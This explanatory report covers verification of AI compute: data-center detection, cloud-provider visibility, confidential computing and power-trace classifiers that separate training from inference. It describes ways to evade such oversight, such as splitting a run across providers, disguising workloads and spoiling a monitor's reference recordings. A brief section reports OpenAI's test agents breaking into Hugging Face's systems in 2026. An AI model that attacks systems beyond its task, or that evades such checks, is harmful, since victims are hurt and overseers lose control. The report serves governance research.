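Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 has nearly three times the compute of Building 1 with the same power, because it assumes Building 3 has newer TPUs. If Google had put older chips in Building 3, the building would look the same from above, and the estimate could be more than twice the true value. Epoch AI lists the site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

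### How much of the world's compute is on the list

Epoch AI's list began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites had about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the compute that chip makers had delivered. By December 3, 2026, coverage had risen to about 46%, with a range of 30 to 79%. The range is wide because both the compute at each site and the world total are estimates.

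Coverage tripled in about a year while the world's stock of chips kept growing. This suggests that much of what was missing in 2025 was missing because researchers hadn't studied it yet, not because it was hidden. The same is probably true of much of what is missing now. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and studies the largest sites first. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

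Uneven access to permits is another limitation. Some local governments in the United States put them online and others don't, and the rules vary even more abroad. Without permits, outsiders have little information about a site until construction starts.

### Secrecy before construction

Developers often keep a project secret while they negotiate for land, power and tax breaks. They ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to tell the public about the project. Developers may also use a company whose name residents won't recognize, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Secrecy can get the developer better terms on land and subsidies, or let it make locations compete for the project, according to the Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026).

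Counts of localities, projects and proposals all show that NDAs are common. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* reports that Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found them in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. Wisconsin Watch found them in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, together worth more than $57 billion, and found secrecy in the other three. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes a review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states, which found that most involved both NDAs and apparent shell companies.

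The practice continued in 2026. Turner (2026) reported in *‘Out of the conversation’* that officials had signed NDAs in four of the nine municipalities with data center projects in Pennsylvania's "fast track" permit program. A fifth municipality stopped answering the reporters' requests. Spotlight PA (2026) found that the signers in Pennsylvania included township supervisors, county commissioners and a member of the governor's cabinet, and that Amazon Web Services was one of the companies involved.

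Reporters found at least 54 nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that elected officials in Louisiana had signed since early 2024, though not all of them concerned data centers (Michigan Public, *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, 2026). Local leaders in parts of Wyoming with many data centers said they had never signed an NDA about one (McFarland, *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*, 2026).

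These agreements delay discovery more than they prevent it. In December 2024 the developer Applied Digital signed the first NDAs for a site in Boyce, Louisiana, under code names such as "Project Lightning". A local board approved the project in April 2026, and in May the state announced it as a $3.6 billion campus that would use 300 megawatts in its first phase. The public learned the details well over a year after the first NDAs, too late to influence the decision. But outsiders could still follow the site's construction for about a year before it could begin operating.

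Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that securities law is the main reason for the NDAs, according to Michigan Public. News of a large project can affect a listed company's share price, and an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. But officials in West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted the full agreement with the company online, including the terms for power and water.

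*US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported on August 21 that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to prohibit NDAs of this kind. By then, only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure. Business groups have opposed the bills. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned the agreements at the agencies he oversees, but the ban doesn't cover townships or counties.

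The bills take different approaches:

- One in the Minnesota Legislature would ban local elected officials from signing certain NDAs.
- A Wisconsin bill would ban the agreements but keep protection for trade secrets, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).
- A Pennsylvania bill would change the state's public records law, according to Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements*.
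- A North Dakota draft would penalize the company, which could lose its permit if an NDA came to light later, according to News From The States.

A 2026 Florida law on data centers does not ban NDAs with state agencies, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds data centers, becoming the first major technology company to do so, according to Bisnow.

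Even a complete ban would mainly help outsiders learn about large projects earlier. It would do little to reveal small sites, which may not require a new building or negotiations with local officials.

### How detection weakens with size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how well outsiders could detect sites of different sizes. They treat finding hidden chips as one of three tasks in enforcing an international limit on AI. They focus on cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as a site gets smaller.

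| Compute (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. An array of towers next to a small building is therefore a strong clue that it is a data center. Some large sites, including Abilene, use air-cooled chillers instead, but they stand out because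 they have so many chillers.

The most direct evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. But there were only four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100e rests on this one analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

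A classifier with a high detection rate can still raise too many false alarms to be useful for searching a whole country. If it examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly labeled 1% of them as data centers, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, so the false alarms could easily outnumber the real sites. This may explain why the Federation of American Scientists is skeptical about finding data centers from scratch even though a classifier can recognize them.

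Electricity records are a second way to find data centers. A data center draws a large, steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can see a 10-megawatt load of this kind, but it can't tell from the load alone that the customer runs AI chips, because factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, there are far more buildings to consider. The records are most useful together with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. Usually, only the utility or the government can provide the records.

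*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests asking suppliers of data center equipment for their records, since a data center contains many specialized components besides its chips.

The 10-megawatt limit will correspond to more compute as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten equate it with 10,000 H100e because a site with H100s needs about a kilowatt per chip. With the chips that Epoch AI assumes for Building 3 in Omaha, 10 megawatts would support about 14,000 H100e, and with those it forecasts for Building 5 in 2028, about 51,000. A rule that relies on finding every site above a certain amount of compute would therefore become harder to enforce, even if satellites and classifiers worked as well as they do now.

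All of this assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, 10,000 H100e would need about two years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, while 100,000 H100e would need about ten weeks.

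### Chips without a known owner

Sales figures put a rough limit on how much compute could be hidden. Of about 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI assigned 15.7 million (78%) to named companies, 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million to other buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They describe the units as chips, but Epoch AI's totals are in H100e, and a million H100e would be only about 400,000 B200s.

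The figure of one million is a judgment rather than a count. It is probably much too high as a limit on a single cluster, because a cluster that large would require one party to own all the untraced chips and keep them in one place. The smaller neoclouds probably own many of them.

In other respects the limit may be too low, because the world's stock of chips has grown since the end of 2025 and some chips with a named owner in the data may belong to someone else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, but those chips still appear in the makers' sales, presumably under another buyer.

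Outsiders can know who owns compute without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's site list leaves out about 54% of the world's AI compute, but only 22% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 has no named company as its owner. The two figures have different dates, and the coverage estimate is uncertain. If both are roughly right, more than half of the compute missing from the list belongs to companies that outsiders can name and could ask for its location.

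## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's work

A cloud provider knows far more about a job than outsiders do, because it assigns the chips, supplies the power and sends the bill. It normally knows who the customer is, how many chips they are using and for how long. It can often work out what kind of job is running. But it usually doesn't read the code, data or model, because its contracts forbid this. Newer chips can also prevent it from doing so.

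*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what providers can learn about their customers' work. It argued that governments could use compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. It drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial ones.

### One job, stage by stage

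Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 25 days to train a language model. When it opens an account, the provider records names, addresses, payment details, tax identifiers, and the devices and IP addresses used to log in. A customer can fake much of this. But at $1.50 per chip per hour, roughly the price of a long-term rental in August 2025, this job would cost $18 million, so the provider has good reason to find out who is paying.

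The company that pays for compute may be a front for another, and the provider has to investigate to find out who controls it. Banks do this with high-risk clients, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks for the largest cloud customers. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Such checks are more practical for frontier training than for cloud services in general, because few customers rent that much compute.

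When a customer reserves chips, the provider records their type, their number and the hours of use, because it bills for them. The customer can hardly falsify these records, since the provider assigns the machines. The provider also knows the layout of the network, and therefore which machines can exchange data fast enough to work on one job. A request for 20,000 chips on one fast network suggests a large training run, although serving a popular model can require as many.

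While a customer's job runs, the provider collects telemetry, which is readings from the chips and servers. It monitors power, temperature and network traffic to keep the machines working properly. It can also measure how busy each chip's cores are and how much data moves in and out of the chip's memory, and some providers do this routinely. How much the provider can measure depends on the type of rental. Usually it runs its own software, called a hypervisor, beneath the customer's. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, while the provider still controls the network. The provider can still measure power and traffic, but it may need the customer's help to get readings from inside the chips.

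A customer can disguise a job by using unusual number formats or leaving chips partly idle. This wastes computing time, which is expensive in a run worth tens of millions of dollars.

The provider also meters how much data the customer stores and how much enters or leaves the data center, but it doesn't normally look at the contents. According to Heim and colleagues, providers open customer data without permission only to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. In 2022, for example, the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The same restrictions protect the customer's code and the model it is training.

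| Stage | Recorded by default | Available if the provider looks | Closed by contract or encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Names, addresses, payment details, logins | Who ultimately controls the customer | – |
| Chips and hours | Type, number, time in use | – | – |
| Network | Layout, volume of traffic | Which machines exchange data, and in what pattern | Content of the traffic |
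| Telemetry | Power, temperature, faults | Activity of cores and memory | Possibly readings from inside the chip |
| Stored data | Volume, location | – | Content |
| Code and model | – | – | Code, training data, parameters |

### What these records can establish

In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged how well providers could carry out four kinds of checks:

- Who the customer is: likely feasible, if the provider concentrates on large customers
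- What kind of job is running: likely feasible for large-scale training and inference
- How much compute the customer used: feasible, by several methods
- Which data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test: not possible without seeing code or data

A provider could ask the customer to declare the kind of job and then compare the declaration with its own records. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them almost constantly busy, move data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the outside world. Automated classifiers have done well in tests, but commercial data centers run more varied workloads than the tests included.

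Newer training methods make some of these signs less reliable. DiLoCo and its successors let a cluster train a model jointly with distant sites, so the cluster may have regular outside traffic. Reinforcement learning also mixes training with inference. Heim and colleagues had warned that the signs would change with algorithms and hardware, and that providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

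### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit

A dispute over Azure, Microsoft's cloud, shows what a provider can learn without reading a customer's data. After employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that this first review had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

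On August 6, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 that the company had found evidence for parts of the report. The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's data. Those records contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

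Such records can show where a customer stores data and which services it buys, but not whether the files contain phone calls. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The first review had also drawn on internal documents and found nothing wrong. The second began with precise allegations, so the reviewers probably knew where to look. A provider that searches its records without specific allegations may therefore miss a breach of its terms. The case also shows that a provider can cut off a customer without proving exactly what the customer did. Both accounts come from Microsoft, which did not say how much storage the ministry used or how strong the evidence was.

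### Confidential computing

A contract forbids the provider to look at customer data but doesn't make looking impossible. Confidential computing is meant to do that. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which a processor keeps code and data out of reach of all other software on the machine, including the provider's. Nvidia's H100 has such a mode, as do data center processors from AMD and Intel. In outline, it works as follows:

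1. The customer sends its data to the provider in encrypted form.
2. The processor loads the customer's software in protected mode and computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that would change if anyone altered the software.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the key that decrypts the data.
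5. The processor decrypts the data in protected mode and encrypts the results before they leave it.

The provider still learns a lot about the job. It assigns the machines, so it knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, and it can estimate compute from the bill. It can also see how much traffic the machines send and to which addresses. It can measure the power they draw and may be able to infer the kind of job, since some researchers have classified workloads from power readings alone. It could lose the detailed readings from inside the chips, which chip makers have a reason to block in protected mode because they might reveal something about the data.

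Attestation could also let a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest. For example, a regulator that wants to know how many operations a training run took could agree with the customer on a small program that counts them and reports only the total. The program runs in protected mode alongside the training software, and the chip signs the program's fingerprint together with its result. If the signature and fingerprint are correct, the regulator can trust the total without seeing the data or the model. A customer could similarly prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular score.

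This would make some of the detailed checks in the 2024 assessment possible, but according to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use at that time. Researchers had also worked less on proofs about training runs than on proofs about finished models. Even a perfect proof would cover only the participating chips and jobs, so it couldn't show that the customer hadn't trained another model elsewhere. As with location checks, extracting a chip's secret key would defeat the proof.

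### Counting operations from a bill

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's jobs performed. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on total operations partly because providers already bill customers by the chip-hour and can easily convert chip-hours into operations. For the company with 20,000 H100s, the calculation is:

- Chip-hours: 20,000 × 25 days × 24 hours = 12 million
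- Most operations possible: 12 million × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Operations at 40% utilization: 0.4 × 8.5 × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second line is an upper limit for work with 8-bit numbers. The provider needs telemetry to get closer to the true figure. Counters in each chip record how many instructions it has carried out, and memory traffic gives a rougher indication. Power readings also help, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

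Even an exact count of the compute a customer used covers everything the customer ran. The customer could have trained one model, trained twenty smaller ones, or served a finished model to users. The total is therefore an upper limit on the compute used for any single job, and the provider needs some form of workload classification to narrow it down.

### Dividing a run among three providers

Suppose the company also rents the same number of chips for the same time from each of two other providers and uses all three clusters to train one model. The full run takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, which was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump has since revoked that order.

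| Estimate | Each provider | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from the bill | 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Operations performed, at 40% utilization | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The run is just above the threshold, but each provider's total is below it, even if the provider assumes that the chips ran at their peak rate the whole time. With only two providers, each would calculate a ceiling of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and notice that the customer might have crossed the threshold. In general, a customer can keep every ceiling below the threshold if it divides the run equally and

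number of providers > size of the run ÷ (utilization × threshold)

At 40% utilization, a run the size of Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have to be split among 13 providers to stay under the threshold at each one. If each provider counted the operations actually performed instead of the maximum the chips could perform, six would be enough. Counting the maximum makes a divided run harder to hide, but it also raises more false alarms. Any customer that rented 20,000 H100s for 30 days would exceed the threshold, even if it only ran a chatbot.

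Heim and colleagues therefore recommended that providers also look at how fast a customer uses compute. In the example, each provider could calculate that the customer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days if it kept its chips. But this test would flag many more customers now than in 2024, so it is less useful for picking out suspicious ones. In 2024, Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. This estimate was somewhat too high even then, because that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, about 16,000 H100s or 6,400 B200s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and many more customers can rent that many chips.

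The 2024 paper also says a well-chosen threshold should discourage this kind of evasion. If the threshold is slightly above the compute used for existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to divide its run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. At the time, few companies had enough chips to supply a share. Finding enough providers is probably easier now, because there are dozens of neoclouds and each share needs fewer chips. In the example, 7,900 B200s could replace the 20,000 H100s at each provider. The threshold would also have to rise well above 10²⁶ FLOP to stay above the compute used for existing models.

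A training run divided among cloud providers can leave traces in their network records. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, a company using Streaming DiLoCo to train a trillion-parameter model would send about 11 Gbit/s from each cluster to the others, or nearly three petabytes in 25 days. Each provider could see that the traffic was going to other clouds, but encryption would hide its contents.

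The company could avoid most of this traffic by using the three providers one after another. It would train for 25 days at each and copy the unfinished model to the next, but the run would take 75 days. The parameters take up two terabytes, and the other data needed to continue training would add several times as much. Two transfers of that size would hardly look suspicious for a customer changing providers.

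A provider can easily detect a run divided among its own data centers. To detect one divided among several providers, they would have to compare customer records. Sharing those records could breach confidentiality and, because the providers compete, raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on what providers may share. Heim and colleagues suggested a system that would let them compare records without revealing other customer information.

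### Resellers and shared accounts

A provider doesn't always deal directly with the company whose computing job it runs. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and rents them out again, the neocloud's customer is Microsoft. The neocloud can measure power and traffic at the site, and Microsoft knows who its own customer is, but neither company necessarily has both kinds of information. Each extra reseller adds another set of records to connect. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that foreign resellers of American cloud services also be required to identify their customers.

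A provider may mistake the combined use of several research teams sharing one account for one very large training run, or mistake a company with accounts under several subsidiaries for several small customers. Payment details and login addresses can help the provider link accounts, but a customer that wants to stay hidden can use different ones for each account. Heim and colleagues listed reliably linking accounts to real companies or people among the problems that still needed work.

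A company may rent chips for inference, running a model and selling access to it over the internet. The cloud provider can identify this company as its customer, but it may have no record of the people who use the model. The company may be the only one that knows who they are.

### Developers that use their own chips

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models on chips they own, so no independent provider can check what they report. This arrangement is common at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI had about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100e available to the five frontier developers at the end of 2025, and their own companies probably owned most of that hardware.

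A company that runs a job on its own compute has technical records at least as good as a cloud provider's, and no customer contract stops it from reading the code. But the same company runs the job, keeps the records and benefits if a regulator doesn't look too closely. Heim and colleagues suggested protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections by the regulator, and rules like those for companies that run their own banks. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use of compute in the same way as cloud customers' use.

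A cloud provider that is legally separate from an AI developer may still not be fully independent of it. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each provider has a financial stake in a customer it might have to report. Heim and colleagues recommended extra outside scrutiny of such partnerships.

Even a developer that wants to report accurately may not know everything its own jobs are doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The attack peaked from July 11 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it did not know which model the attacker was using, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

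OpenAI didn't know at first that the attacker was its own system. Forlini reports that on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. It connected its agents to the attack on July 20, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found during the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

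OpenAI needed about a week after the height of the attack to identify the source, even though it could examine its own models, code and logs. A cloud provider would normally have only billing records and telemetry. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed related activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI is still reviewing how its procedures contributed.

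OpenAI may have kept track of its compute throughout the delay. It knew that it was running a cybersecurity test and with which models, and it could presumably have stated how many chips the test used. But it didn't know what the agents were doing during the test. A regulator that asked only about the size and type of a job could probably have received a correct answer from OpenAI that week and still have learned nothing about the attack.

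## Telling training from other work by measurement

A large training run makes a data center's power demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm, often about once a second, while inference has no such steady rhythm. In 2026 researchers used this rhythm and related traces to tell the two apart, first with readings from the chips, then with a probe on a chip's power cables, and then with a simulated meter for a whole data center. None of these methods needs access to the customer's code, data or model. They distinguish training from inference well when nobody is trying to hide anything, but they are much worse at measuring how large a job was.

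### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips run text through the model (the forward pass), trace the errors back through it to compute the gradient (the backward pass), and update the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training a model on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it on the same text.

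The chips in a large cluster draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, each cycle takes about a second, computing fills 55 to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

All the chips in a run go through the cycle together, so their power swings add up. Ten thousand chips in step produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one chip's. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 chips. In a run on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, there were no other chips to synchronize with, and the cycle changed the power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

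An inference service handles many requests at once, adding new ones and removing finished ones at every step. For each request, the chips first process the prompt, which takes intense arithmetic, and then generate the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed. The service's power draw also fluctuates, but the mix of work changes too often for a steady rhythm to form.

A snapshot of how hard a chip is working is not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 variations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training. Prompt processing came especially close to training. To distinguish such work from training, a classifier has to track how the readings change over time.

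### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs can report once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out of the chip. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the job, whereas reading detailed performance counters, another method, adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

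They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it 30-second stretches of readings. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not learned from. It recognized 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. Five-second stretches gave almost the same accuracy.

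The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. On one desktop computer, they compared the power the GPU reported with the power measured by a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the readings were reliable as long as nobody tampered with them.

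As in the search for data centers from above, false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false alarm rate is only a few percent. This could happen, for example, at a provider with 100,000 GPUs, of which 1,000 are training a model.

- Training GPUs flagged: 0.989 × 1,000 = 989
- Other GPUs flagged: 0.0306 × 99,000 ≈ 3,029
- Share of flagged GPUs that are really training: 989 ÷ (989 + 3,029) ≈ 25%

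The provider could raise the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more training. It could also look for large groups of connected chips that the classifier flags for days, since a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. This would remove random errors, but not false alarms from an inference service that resembles training, because such a service could set off the alarm on all its chips repeatedly.

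Detection fell to between 43 and 87% against the hardest disguises, which the classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari argue, however, that hiding training would waste too much computing to be practical at frontier scale.

Whether anyone can trust the readings depends on who controls the machine. A cloud provider can use them to check a customer if the provider's own software collects them. A regulator that monitors a company's own data center has less reason to trust them, because the company could send false readings or replay old ones. For the regulator's case, Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that keeps the operator from altering the readings, a signed channel to the regulator, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

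### A probe on the power cable

A verifier, the outside party that checks whether an operator's declaration is true, can avoid this problem by bringing its own instrument. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The coil senses the magnetic field that the current produces, and they sampled its signal 10 million times a second.

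The study used 930 recordings of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, with ten recordings of each model for one form of inference and ten for each of three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

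The parameter update was the easiest phase to recognize. During it, the current drops briefly and its frequency pattern changes, probably because memory speed limits this phase more than arithmetic does. Accuracy was still 94.6% with only about 38,000 samples a second, so a verifier could use a slower, cheaper instrument.

The detection rate for the hardest disguise fell to between 48 and 88% when the classifier had not seen that disguise before. An extra test brought the rate back up to at least 98%. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69%.

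The inference recordings cover only the reading of prompts, but a real service also generates answers. A classifier can fail on ordinary work that was missing from its examples, as one did in a later experiment.

### Comparing the current with declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings, also from an H200. One flagged every recording of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of them but missed one hidden training run completely. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which result each would give.

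Kimpson tested a different approach. The operator declares every kind of work the chip will do, and the verifier records the current the chip draws during each one. The verifier then flags anything that doesn't resemble these recordings, so it can build the monitor without examples of forbidden work.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. One set of reference recordings taught the monitor to recognize declared work. The alarm threshold was the score that 5% of the five-second windows in a second set exceeded. To avoid reacting to single errors, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

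The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. Disguises made almost no difference, though none had been adapted to this detector. On the test day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included 28 minutes of declared inference, all of it generating answers. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. At a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, that rate would make the alarms useless.

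The method also depends on the reference recordings being complete and honestly made. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. When he left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second, the unfamiliar recordings pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Training during the reference recordings can have the same effect.

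The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and periodically test the monitor on known training runs. In the silent failure, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed it. Detecting subtler failures requires test runs that more closely resemble the declared work. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

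An alarm means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. While the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method suits a site with a few fixed tasks better than a cloud data center, where the operator would have to declare everything customers might run and the verifier would have to record it.

### One meter for a whole data center

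The campus in Abilene has about 400,000 GPUs, so putting a probe on each would be a huge amount of work. Kimpson and colleagues examined whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect training. Companies keep detailed power data confidential, so the team simulated a data center. Its main job gets 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector has to classify the main job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

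The rhythm of a real run wanders, because an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. In the simulation, such a test found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. The team therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a changing tone:

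1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, calculate how strong the power swings are at each frequency, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

score = (sum of the strengths along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

4. Report training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of the traces with inference as the main job exceed.

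The strengths are on a logarithmic scale. A training run produces a strong swing at nearly the same frequency in frame after frame, so its path has high values and few penalties. Inference can produce equally large swings, but they are spread over many frequencies, and a path that jumps between them is penalized for each jump.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm varied a lot. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. If the rhythm repeats once a second, such a meter always measures the same point in the cycle and records a constant value. One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari because they had eight signals besides power. An electricity meter that records a total every fifteen minutes would not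 work for this purpose.

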